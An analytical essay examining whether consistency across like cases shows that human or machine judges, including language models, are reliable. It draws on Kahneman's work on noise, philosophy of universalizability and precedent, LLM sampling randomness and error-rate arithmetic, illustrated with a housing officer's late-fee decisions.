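# Consistency Across Cases as a Test of Reliable Moral Judgment

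## The argument for consistent machine judges

Consistency across cases means giving like cases like verdicts. Like cases are cases that do not differ in any feature that bears on the right verdict, and a verdict is the answer a judge gives on a case, such as "wrong", "guilty" or "four years in prison". The word "judge" covers more here than the person on the bench. A housing officer, a doctor, a survey respondent facing a moral question, a formula and a computer program can all give verdicts. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long counted inconsistency as a defect, and psychologists have found a good deal of it in people. A computer can apply one method to every case that comes in, so several writers have concluded that machines could judge better than people do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

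1. Human judges give like cases different verdicts.
2. Doing so is a fault, and a sign that the judge is unreliable.
3. Machines can give like cases the same verdict.
4. So machines could be more reliable judges than people.

Few supporters state all four lines of the argument, and they mean different things by consistency. The last line follows only loosely from the others, because a judge without one fault can still have many others. It makes most sense as a claim that holds when other things are equal.

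### Who makes the argument

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give the fullest version of the argument in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical, such as when two judges in one courthouse hand down different sentences for the same crime, or a single judge decides one way on Monday and another on Wednesday. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average. In their New York Times essay, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), they explain the difference with a bathroom scale: a scale that reads too heavy on average is biased, and one that shows a new weight every time someone steps on it is noisy. They call criminal sentencing partly a lottery because so much depends on which judge gets the case. Noisy errors also don't cancel out. If half of a company's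 recruiters favour men and the other half favour women, the company has no overall bias but still hires many of the wrong people.

Premise 2 contains two complaints, one about fairness and one about error. Sunstein (2022) makes both in *Governing by Algorithm?*, arguing that algorithms prevent unequal treatment and reduce mistakes when they eliminate noise. The fairness complaint holds even where nobody knows the right sentence, but the error complaint assumes that there is one. If two like cases have the same right verdict and get different ones, at least one of the verdicts they get is wrong. In a 2018 conversation reported by Relihan in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Kahneman said that a lot of noise limits how accurate an organisation can be.

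Consistency is appealing as a standard for moral judgment partly because noise can be measured without knowing the right answers, which people dispute. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein ask the reader to picture shooting targets from behind, where the bull's-eye isn't visible. The reader can still see which team's shots are scattered, but can't tell which of two tight clusters is on the mark.

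The three co-authors are blunt about premise 3. In *Noise*, a summary with the same title as their book, Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms "noise-free" and credit much of their good performance to that. Kahneman (2019) goes further in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*. He advises replacing humans with algorithms "whenever possible" and sees no reason to reserve evaluation (deciding how good an outcome is) for human beings, which extends the argument from forecasting to judgments of value. Sibony and Sunstein are more guarded. They grant that people may expect a fair hearing from a qualified human, and that an algorithm trained on biased data may remove noise and add bias. They also recommend remedies that keep the human judge, such as guidelines or averaging several independent opinions. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in the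 Michigan Law Review, reports complaints about the book's inaccurate statistics, half-baked discussion and neglect of earlier scholarship.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, offers a shorter version of the argument for developers. In *Toward More Consistent Decision-Making*, he says it would be blatantly unfair for a judge to sentence one defendant to three years in prison and another to 30 days for the same crime in identical circumstances. He contrasts this with a trained neural network, which always gives the same output for the same input. Ng still wants developers to check their systems for bias, and treats consistency as a further point in a project's favour. But one of his own examples is in tension with premise 2. He measured how much a doctor, "Alice", disagreed with her own diagnoses between morning and afternoon, and concluded that the score reflected the ambiguity of the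 task more than her competence. If that is right, some inconsistency is a sign of a hard question and tells us little about the person answering it.

The latest statement of the argument is *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a debating speech published on the media-law blog Inforrm in November 2026. Zoe McCallum, who practises media, data and public law at Matrix, presents it as the opinion of Claude, Anthropic's language model, "as told to" McCallum, and a note adds that the views are not necessarily those of either. Consistency is the first of four advantages it lists for an AI judge, followed by assessing credibility, transparent reasoning and speed. McCallum's reason, which differs from Ng's, is that an AI trained on every case in every legal database would know every earlier judgment and so be more consistent on both law and facts. The speech gives no measurement of how consistent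 such a judge would be. It also opens with a well-known finding that parole boards are kinder after lunch, which, according to a footnote, is contested.

Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a commentary on the speech, points out that the same reasoning would apply to any system for evaluating people, including academic and career evaluation. Downes does not accept the reasoning, arguing that human judges sense differences between cases that they cannot name or offer as an explanation, and that a system working from abstractions overlooks these differences.

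### Four kinds of consistency

An example helps to separate what these writers conflate. A housing officer is deciding whether to waive late fees for three tenants. Tenant A paid two weeks late after a hospital stay. The other two cases are otherwise the same, but Tenant B writes a clumsy letter and Tenant C is late for the fifth time.

| Kind of consistency | What it requires | Late-fee test |
|---|---|---|
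| Repeat consistency | The same verdict when the identical case comes back | The officer sees A's file again a month later |
| Invariance | The same verdict when only morally irrelevant features of a case or its wording change | The officer compares badly with well-written letters: A and B |
| Agreement between judges | The same verdict from different judges on the same case | Two officers read A's file separately |
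| Consistency of principle | Verdicts on different cases that the same reasons can justify together | The officer decides both A and C and has reasons that fit both |

An officer who always charges tenants who write clumsy letters has perfect repeat consistency but no invariance, because he always gives A the waiver and never gives it to B. Ten officers with the same prejudice would also agree with one another. Two other officers might be steady, ignore bad prose and be able to defend every decision, but consistently disagree about tenant A because one thinks illness excuses lateness and the other thinks rent is due whatever happens.

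Consistency of principle is harder to observe from outside because it depends on the officer's reasons. Suppose the officer waives A's fee because nobody can deal with the rent from a hospital bed, but charges C, who was also in hospital and has a record of late payment. The two verdicts are consistent in principle only if the officer also thinks that such a record weakens the excuse, and would apply that view to the next tenant who has one. An officer with no such reason might still charge C every time the file came back.

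Software can have the same gap. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, whether a chatbot broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. The model found a violation when it checked that rule alone, but none when it checked a long rulebook containing the rule. It might repeat each answer on every run, yet no single reading of the rule would justify both.

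Researchers can also confuse these kinds of inconsistency when they measure them. If an officer decides by tossing a coin, wording has no effect on the verdicts, yet A and B will still get different ones half of the time. So a researcher who wants to know whether wording sways a judge first has to measure how often that judge's verdicts change when the same case is repeated word for word.

Sibony and Sunstein's division of noise into three kinds bears on premise 3. In "occasion noise", one judge varies from day to day; in "level noise", some judges are harsher than others overall; and in "pattern noise", judges differ over which cases deserve harshness. Occasion noise is a lack of repeat consistency, and the other two are a lack of agreement. A machine that always gives the same output for the same input has repeat consistency, and if an office sends every file to that one machine, disagreement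 between officers disappears too. This doesn't guarantee invariance, because B's file is a different input from A's. Ng adds that a trained model will typically give similar outputs for similar inputs, which would help B. But C's file is also very similar to A's, with perhaps one number changed, and plenty of people would want that number to count. The similarity of two inputs doesn't show whether the difference between them matters morally. McCallum's hope for a judge that knows every precedent seems nearer to consistency of principle, which would require more than giving the same output for the same input.

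### How a language model reaches a verdict

The machines Kahneman had in mind include the mechanical rule, a fixed procedure, such as a formula, that always turns the same inputs into the same output. A language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers written questions, instead uses chance to write its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then makes a random draw weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. According to Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities.

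Suppose a model has read tenant A's file and, when it reaches the verdict, gives "waive" a probability of 60% and "charge" 40%. At temperature 1, the software samples with those probabilities, so four runs in ten go against the tenant. Halving the temperature squares the odds, making the split about 69 to 31. At temperature zero, the software always picks the more likely word, at least in theory.

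In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly alters the total, and that order varied with how many requests the server was handling at once. Once the engineers had fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the system ran more slowly. A separate speed test took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 with the ordinary software. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes intentional randomness, which designers choose, from implementation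 randomness, which comes from the way the system runs.

A model can word its answer differently each time and still reach the same verdict. When *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) put one question twice to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the working differed but the final answer was the same. Verdicts are more likely to change in close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, with the temperature above zero, implementation randomness had a negligible effect on tokens whose probability was near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes a 60–40 verdict on a late fee.

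Users cannot always reduce the randomness, either. R1 ignores the temperature setting. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a request that sets the temperature can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). For language models, premise 3 is therefore partly a claim about how engineers run the system and which settings they let users change.

### What bears on each premise

Premises 1 and 3 are both about like cases, so they depend on an account of what makes two cases alike, and on whether C is like A. Given such an account, researchers can test premise 1 by measuring how stable people's moral judgments are over time and how much judges differ on the same case. They can test premise 3 by comparing formulas with experts, repeating or rewording a case for a language model, and checking whether different models, or successive versions of one model, agree. Researchers can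 test both premises at once by giving the same case files to models and human judges.

Premise 2 is more a question for philosophy and law. It depends on how much we can learn from consistency about whether a verdict is correct. Particularists, who hold that sound moral judgment does not depend on general moral principles, have reason to doubt it. So do lawyers who prefer standards to rules. A standard such as "drive reasonably" leaves the judge to decide which facts matter, while a rule such as "65 mph" settles that in advance. Equity and mercy raise further difficulties. Equity means correcting a general rule where its generality gives the wrong result, and mercy means treating someone less harshly than justice would allow, out of concern for that person.

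Even if all three premises are true, whether the conclusion follows from them is a separate question. A housing officer with a bad policy on hospital stays affects the tenants of one office, while a machine with the same policy might apply it to every late fee in the country.

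## What makes two cases alike

Tenant B's file differs from A's in having a clumsily written letter, and C's differs from A's in showing four earlier late payments. An officer who wants to treat like cases alike first has to decide which of these differences count. Most philosophers and lawyers accept that the principle can't settle this by itself. They disagree about how much the principle adds once something else has settled it.

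### The formal principle of justice

In book V, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a just distribution as a proportion between two people and two shares. Equal people should get equal shares, and a person who deserves twice as much as another should get a share twice as large. Quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. Aristotle adds that everyone accepts distribution by merit but that people mean different things by it: democrats count free birth, oligarchs count wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats count excellence.

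Nobody can apply a rule of proportion without first choosing what to count, and the rule fits opposite choices equally well. Bird and Adler (2020) point out in *The Idea of Equality* that the classical case for treating people equally has the same formal structure as Aristotle's case for treating some of them unequally.

Two twentieth-century writers distinguished the duty to treat like cases alike from the criteria for likeness. The Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman held that all members of the same category must receive the same treatment. ICAR's *Rule of Justice* lists some of the categories people use, including merit, birth and need. Two employees who do the same job belong in the same category if pay is based on work, but not if it is based on need and only one of them has children. Perelman thought people could use reason to check an act against a rule, and a rule against the value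 behind it, but not to prove the value itself. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also had a two-part view, according to *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022). He combined the precept to treat like cases alike and different cases differently with legal criteria for which cases count as alike.

Heller (1987) explains in *Beyond Justice* why plain facts can't supply the criteria for whether two cases are alike. Two people may both be eighteen, but they are equals as eighteen-year-olds only if some norm applies to people of that age, such as a law that lets them vote.

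### Supervenience and universalizability

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines one set of properties as supervening on another when the first can't differ unless the second does. In ethics, this means that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If waiving the fee is right for A and wrong for C, something besides rightness must differ between their cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* calls the underlying features base properties.

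Supervenience constrains a judge very little, because it rules out different verdicts only for exact duplicates. Any two real cases differ in something, if only the tenant's name, and an officer who waives A's fee and charges B can cite a difference between the letters. Supervenience gives a reason to want repeat consistency, since an officer who sees A's file a second time has no new difference to cite, but it doesn't settle which features of the file matter.

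R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, defended a stronger requirement, universalizability. Under this requirement, anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case is committed to the same judgment about every case with the same universal features, which are features that a person can describe without naming a particular individual. "Because she is Tenant A" and "because it's me" therefore don't qualify as reasons. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines a creditor who wants to send his debtor to prison but owes money to a third person. If the creditor thinks he ought to imprison his debtor, he has to accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him. A creditor who owes nothing has to imagine that he is in debt and apply the same test.

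Hare's requirement applies to imaginary cases as well as real ones, so the officer who dislikes clumsy letters must be willing to pay the fee himself in an imaginary case where he writes as badly as B. Many people would give up the policy rather than accept this. But an officer who sincerely thinks that bad writers, himself included, deserve the fee can go on charging them.

The British philosopher Peter Winch denied that every moral judgment has to meet such a requirement. His paper *The Universalizability of Moral Judgments* (1965) criticizes an earlier version by Henry Sidgwick, using an example from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. On a British warship in 1797, shortly after two mutinies, the master-at-arms falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor with a stammer, of inciting another mutiny. Billy can't get his answer out and strikes the man dead. Captain Vere thinks Billy morally innocent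 but persuades a court to convict him under naval law, and Billy is hanged.

Winch concluded that he could not have condemned Billy in the same situation. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, which defends Winch, explains that many philosophers would insist that either Winch or Vere must be wrong, but Winch refused to draw that conclusion. According to The Montreal Review, his exemption covers only certain first-person judgments, such as a captain's conclusion about what he himself must do. Within that class, though, two judges could disagree about the same case without either being mistaken, and agreement between judges would lose some of its appeal.

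Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that the person acting is relevant to the judgment, but finds Winch's own judgment inconsistent. The first point also supports a reply to Winch. If Vere's character helps make the conviction right for Vere, then it is a feature of the case, and anyone with that character in that position should do the same. On this view, Winch's situation was not like Vere's. This reply preserves universalizability but narrows its application, because the more of the judge's character the description includes, the fewer other cases it fits.

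Other critics doubt the example itself. Thomas (1997), in *Values Reasons and Perspectives*, finds it unclear whether Winch and Vere judge on the same evaluative basis. If they don't, they may just disagree about values. Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, argues that the examples show only that people face dilemmas when moral theory gives them no answer. Winch's exemption also seems not to suit a housing office. B's claim to a waiver depends on what happened to B, and B could fairly complain if the decision depended on what a particular officer could live with.

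### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen argued that the principle has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. No two people are alike in every respect, so if "alike" meant that, the principle would apply to nobody.
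2. Any two people are alike in some respect, so if "alike" meant that, everyone would have to get the same treatment.
3. "Alike" must therefore mean morally alike in a certain respect.
4. To call people morally alike is to rely on a standard that prescribes a certain treatment for them.
5. So "treat like people alike" means only that people should get the treatment that the standard prescribes for them.

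Suppose the office's rule is to waive the fee for anyone who was in hospital when the rent fell due, and tenants A and B both qualify. The officer can reach both verdicts without comparing the two tenants, and equality then adds nothing. Westen wanted lawyers to drop the language of equality because he thought it also led them into mistakes. On his view, praising a machine for its consistency would just be praising it for following its rule every time, and whether that is good would depend on the rule.

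Burton, a law professor, replied that the same argument would make rules empty too. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech". Burton imagines one state that makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy and another that makes it a crime to hang any person, including the governor. Both kinds of hanging could express a political opinion, and both harm the governor's interests. A court would have to ask whether each is more like a speech criticising the governor or more like hanging one's spouse. It has to choose the governing rule, interpret it, describe the facts and interpret that description before it can apply the rule to the facts. The housing office would face the same problem in applying its rule to a tenant who spent the week at a child's hospital bedside.

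This is a good answer to the idea that rules can be applied without judgment. But it doesn't give the formal principle any content of its own, since a court can't compare an effigy with a speech without a view of why speech deserves protection.

Westen's claim is a logical one, so a single counterexample would defeat it. *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* tries to provide one. Peters, another law professor, identifies a principle that could also serve as a counterexample. He agrees with Westen that the usual formula is a tautology, but he distinguishes it from the claim that treating one person in a certain way is itself a reason to treat another person that way. Suppose the officer mistakenly waives the fee of a tenant who just forgot to pay, and then a second forgetful tenant applies. The rule requires the officer to charge the second tenant, but Peters's principle counts the first waiver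 as a reason to grant another. The principle therefore adds something to the rule, although in this case it adds a reason to repeat a mistake.

*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that a system of legal precedent treats unlike events and decisions as if they were alike, in order to serve other goals. A court may have good reasons to follow precedent that don't depend on the cases being alike.

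### Reasoning from one case to another

People often compare cases without a rule. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described this in 2012 as moral consistency reasoning. According to *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019), two responses to similar cases are morally inconsistent if they would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were the same. Someone who notices an inconsistency and can't find a relevant difference between the cases has to revise one response or live with the inconsistency.

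Their main example is the true story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death, while fleeing the Nazis. The family started to nurse him, but the mother decided they had to surrender him because the Nazis would murder them all if they found out. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's place. She was repelled by the thought of that family giving Marius up, could see no relevant difference between the two young men, and changed her mind about Jan.

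She could also have removed the conflict by deciding that the Oslo family should surrender Marius, so the comparison alone didn't determine which verdict she changed. Paulo notes that someone who saw the case as one of protecting one's family might think that handing Jan over was right. She kept her verdict on Marius because she was surer of it.

Paulo breaks the process into five steps, using Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving far away.

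1. The reasoner has a quick response to each case: there is a duty to save the first child but none to save the second.
2. Slower thinking registers that the cases are similar and proposes a difference, such as distance.
3. If distance carries no moral weight on reflection, the clash becomes uncomfortable and the reasoner wants to resolve it.
4. The reasoner either revises the less tenable response or proposes another difference, perhaps that many other people could save the starving child.
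5. A new case tests that proposal. Singer puts idle bystanders around the pond and asks whether the duty to help disappears.

The housing officer can do the same with A and C. He waives A's fee, charges C, and gives C's four earlier late payments as the reason. A colleague then invents Tenant D, who has C's payment record but was unconscious for the whole month. If the officer would waive D's fee, a bad record alone can't defeat the excuse of illness. Perhaps he cares whether the illness caused the delay, and took C's record as evidence that C would have paid late anyway. In that case he needs to find out more about C before deciding.

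How often people reason like this is uncertain. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May give the example of people who stop eating factory-farmed meat after comparing pigs with dogs. They also cite trolley experiments, in which people are more likely to condemn diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person if they first condemned pushing a man in front of it to save five others. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that this effect has several rival explanations and that, in one of the main studies, it moved ratings by only half a point on a seven-point scale.

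In a more direct test, reported in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 participants judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Of the paired answers, 62% were inconsistent, though the average gap was only about one point on a six-point scale. The participants then judged the cases again. Those who saw each pair together on one screen fully resolved 52% of their inconsistencies, compared with 38% for those who saw the cases separately. Explicitly asking participants to check their own consistency made no statistically significant difference to the overall reduction in inconsistency. Prompts from other people may work better, since *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people spot inconsistency more readily in someone else's judgments.

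The 62% figure depends on the researchers being right that the pairs were equivalent. Some participants who kept two different answers may have seen a difference they thought mattered. Consistency reasoning depends on the same kind of judgment because, as Paulo says, it requires an independent understanding of which features are relevant. Two cases could share 1,000 features and still call for different verdicts if none of those features matters morally.

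### Two errors, and what a machine has to know

Here are four officers who each apply one policy to every file.

| What the officer counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness only | Waive | Waive | Waive |
| Illness and payment record | Waive | Waive | Charge |
| Illness and quality of the letter | Waive | Charge | Waive |
| Lateness only | Charge | Charge | Charge |

All four officers treat like cases alike by their own criteria. To choose between them, the office has to know what the fee is for. If it covers the cost of handling late rent, illness may be irrelevant, which would make the last officer right. If it is meant to discourage avoidable lateness, that officer is charging people for lateness they couldn't avoid.

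An officer can treat an irrelevant difference as relevant, as the third officer does with B's letter, or miss a relevant difference, as the first officer does if C's record matters. Researchers can detect the prejudice against clumsy letters by rewriting B's letter and checking whether the verdict changes. A missed difference is easier to overlook, because an officer who gives A and C the same verdict looks consistent. Even an officer who ignored the files and charged everyone would pass every test of invariance. The second half of Hart's precept, to treat different cases differently, guards against this, but applying it also requires criteria for which differences matter.

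A list of relevant features may not be enough, either. B's clumsy letter would count in B's favour if it showed that B was still too ill to write properly. Particularists think moral reasons in general can change their force like this from case to case.

A machine's consistency can count in favour of its verdicts only if the machine has a sound way of telling which features matter and whether they weigh for or against a verdict. A formula gets this from the person who writes it. A program trained on an office's past decisions has to learn it from them, and if the officers penalised tenants for writing badly, the program may learn to do the same.

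The machine also needs the relevant facts. If the application form has no box for earlier late payments, A and C become identical inputs, and a consistent program will give them the same verdict whether or not it should. The same form would prevent B's poor writing from affecting the verdict, because the program never receives B's letter. A language model that reads all the correspondence can consider C's record, but B's writing could also influence its verdict.

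## How far consistency shows that a judgment is correct

Suppose the housing officer waives tenant A's fee in March but charges it in April, after rereading the unchanged file. If the question has one right answer, he was wrong at least once. Demaree-Cotton (2014) points out in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that philosophers can identify some moral errors this way even though they disagree about which moral claims are true.

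That makes inconsistency good evidence against a judge. Consistency is much weaker evidence in a judge's favour.

### What a changed verdict proves

Suppose a judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions twice, and each question has one right answer. Let d be the share of questions on which the two answers differ, and b the share on which both are wrong.

1. When the two verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong.
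2. When they match, either both are right or both are wrong.
3. So the average number of wrong verdicts per question is d + 2b.
4. Each question gets two verdicts, so the error rate is half of that, or d/2 + b.
5. Since b can't be negative, the error rate is at least d/2.

If the officer reads 100 files twice and changes his verdict on 18 of them, at least 18 of his 200 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 9%. Nobody can tell from this which verdict in each conflicting pair is wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum average error rate for two officers who each read the files once.

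The argument also works for one officer who reads two versions of a letter, provided that the difference in wording is irrelevant. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, apply it to choices described by either the lives saved or the lives lost. They add that how much unreliability is too much depends on what is at stake.

Demaree-Cotton argues that the wording of a case doesn't always decide the verdict. If it did, and one wording led to "wrong" and another to "not wrong", moral judgments would be only 50% reliable, because only one of the two verdicts can be correct. She estimates how often it does by comparing groups. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants read about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling, to a stranger in one version and to a friend in the other. Of those who read the stranger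 version first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference, 22%, as the chance that the order decided a person's verdict. Across the studies she collected, the chance that the wording or order made no difference averaged about 80%, which she is inclined to think reliable enough to justify moral beliefs, at least provisionally.

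McDonald and colleagues argue that a difference between groups does not show how likely one person's verdict is to change. Some people may move from yes to no while others move from no to yes, and a comparison of groups shows only the net change. If 88% of one group and 66% of the other say yes, the share of people whose verdict would flip could be anything from 22% to 46%. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore showed both versions to the same people.

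In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the law professor Joshua Fischman gives an example of how wide such a range can be. In the US Supreme Court's 2000–2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted for the liberal side 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Fischman calculates that, based on those two figures alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%.

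Another problem with calling judgments 80% reliable on this evidence is that a verdict can stay the same when the wording changes and still be wrong. A flip rate of 20% shows that at least 10% of verdicts are mistaken, but not how many of the stable ones are.

### Steady but wrong

A judge who says "guilty" in every case never changes a verdict, so his d and the lower limit on his error rate are both zero. But if 30 of his 100 defendants are innocent, he is wrong 30 times. A colleague who weighs the evidence and sometimes changes a verdict could easily make fewer errors.

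In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict whether the court had found a violation. The court had found one in 77% of the 22 cases in the main analysis. A rule of always answering "violation" would therefore be consistent and score 77% without considering the facts, but it would be wrong in every case where the court found no violation. GPT-5.4 also scored 77% under two of the three sets of instructions that the researchers tried, and it got one more case right under the third.

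Consistency can't distinguish a good judge from a bad one, because a judge who reversed every verdict would be just as consistent. If the officer had given the opposite verdict each time, he would still have changed his mind on 18 files, but every right verdict would have been wrong. His flip rate of 18% is compatible with any error rate from 9% to 91%. For a judge who never changes a verdict, the range is 0% to 100%.

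Further assumptions narrow the range of possible error rates but don't identify the right one. Suppose the officer has the same chance of error, e, every time he reads any file, and his errors are independent. His two verdicts on a file then differ when one is right and the other is wrong, so d = 2e(1 − e). A flip rate of 18% therefore fits an error rate of either 10% or 90%. To choose between them, an auditor needs other evidence that the officer is usually right, such as his record on cases whose answers came out later. With that evidence, premise 2 of the argument for machines is much more plausible, because among judges who fit these assumptions and are right more often than not, those who change their verdicts less often also make fewer mistakes.

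A group of judges can become more accurate while becoming less consistent. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court's accuracy rises, but its judges no longer all agree.

### Reliability and the truth

Many judgments are numbers, such as a rating of how much hardship a tenant has suffered. Psychologists measure the steadiness of such scores by their reliability. In the standard model, which *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* sets out, an observed score x is the sum of a "true score" t and a random error e. The true score is the average that would emerge over many repetitions. The errors average zero and have no connection with t, so the variances add up:

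variance of x = variance of t + variance of e

Reliability is the share of the variance of x that comes from t, and the correlation between x and t is the square root of that share. Since random error is also uncorrelated with the correct scores, the correlation between a judge's scores and the correct ones can't exceed the square root of the reliability. If an officer's hardship ratings have a reliability of 0.64, their correlation with the tenants' real hardship can be at most 0.80.

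This limit also works in only one direction, because a "true score" in this sense can be wrong. The same chapter describes students who toss a coin and add a year to their age for heads or subtract one for tails. Over many tosses, each student's average comes close to their real age. If every student also subtracted five years, the averages would settle five years too low but still correlate perfectly with the real ages, because subtracting the same amount from every number doesn't change a correlation.

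This formula applies to one judge's scores on many cases with different right answers, so it can't be used with the published figures for moral dilemmas. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports a test-retest correlation across people of 0.66, averaged over six dilemmas. It measures whether participants who were harsher than others about a dilemma in the first week were still harsher in the second. The square root of that correlation, 0.81, isn't a limit on how well anyone follows the moral truth. If a dilemma has one right answer, that answer is the same for every participant, and nothing can correlate with a constant.

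A correlation across people can also be a poor measure of how steady their ratings are. If everyone became two points harsher in the second week, the correlation would be perfect even though every rating had changed. It could also be close to zero when hardly anyone had changed their rating, if nearly everyone had agreed on a single rating in both weeks.

The human rights study had this second difficulty. Raina and colleagues asked three senior law students and three language models to grade GPT-5.4's written reasoning from 1 to 5 on how thoroughly it covered each step of the court's legal test. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the students. But each model's grades correlated weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers concluded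 that the models were consistent with "a shared model pattern" rather than with human judgment.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. The students' grades were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but because most grades were near the top of the scale, chance would produce much of that agreement. When the graders rated conciseness, the models' ratings agreed no more than the students' did, with an alpha of 0.08 for the models and 0.11 for the students.

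The students' average is also an unreliable standard. If one student's grades have a reliability of roughly 0.09, the usual formula for averaging puts the reliability of three students' average at about 0.23. The square root of that, about 0.48, is the highest correlation with the average that even a perfect grader could expect, so the best model's 0.33 may be better than it seems. The study still gives no reason to treat the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy, since all three could be making the same mistakes.

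### Bias and noise

Correlations ignore an error that is the same in every case, which matters a great deal if the error is three years in prison. The formula that Kahneman and his co-authors use counts it. Let r be the right sentence for a crime, x the sentence that a particular judge gives, and m the average of all the judges' sentences. Then:

x − r = (x − m) + (m − r)

Square both sides and average over the judges. The first term becomes the average squared distance of the sentences from their own mean, which is noise². The second is the same for every judge and becomes bias². Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − r), but this averages zero because the distances above and below the mean cancel out. So:

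mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it makes noise as serious a problem as bias.

Suppose the right sentence is five years. Half of the judges give three years and half give seven.

| Who decides | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
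| Judges who give 3 or 7 years | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Machine that always gives 6.5 years | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Machine that always gives 8 years | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The first machine has a smaller error than the judges, although it never gives the right sentence. The second is just as consistent as the first, but its error is more than twice the judges'. A machine with a bias of two years would have the same error as the judges. If a machine has the same bias as the judges it replaces, removing their noise always reduces the error, which supports the argument for machines. But repeating cases doesn't measure the machine's bias, however often it is done.

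The formula also treats a year too many the same as a year too few. Someone who cares only about excessive punishment might count only the errors in sentences above five years. The judges' mean squared error is then 2, because the half who are too lenient add nothing to it. The first machine's is still 2.25, so the noisy judges do better on this measure.

Noise can be split up in the same way as error. Here two judges each sentence the same robber and the same fraudster.

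| | Robber | Fraudster | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 9 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Judge Y | 3 years | 5 years | 4 years |

Each judge's average is one year away from the joint average of five, so level noise, the difference in general harshness, is 1. If X were simply a year harsher than average, X would give the robber seven years and the fraudster five. X gives the robber two years more than that and the fraudster two years less, while Y's sentences differ from what Y's general leniency would predict by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so pattern noise is 2. If each judge's mood also moves every sentence up or down by a year at random, occasion noise is 1. The squares add up to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

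Giving X the same files twice would reveal only occasion noise, which is a sixth of the total noise. A judge can decide the same cases the same way twice and still belong to a court whose judges disagree widely with one another. Kahneman tells Nesterak that he is mainly interested in the differences between people.

Pattern noise, the largest part here, may include some correct verdicts. Suppose, leaving aside the effect of moods, that the robber deserves nine years and the fraudster three. X then gives the right sentence in both cases. If the court makes both judges adopt their average, six years for the robber and four for the fraudster, its mean squared error falls from 10 to 5, but X now gives the wrong sentence in both cases.

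### Questions without one right answer

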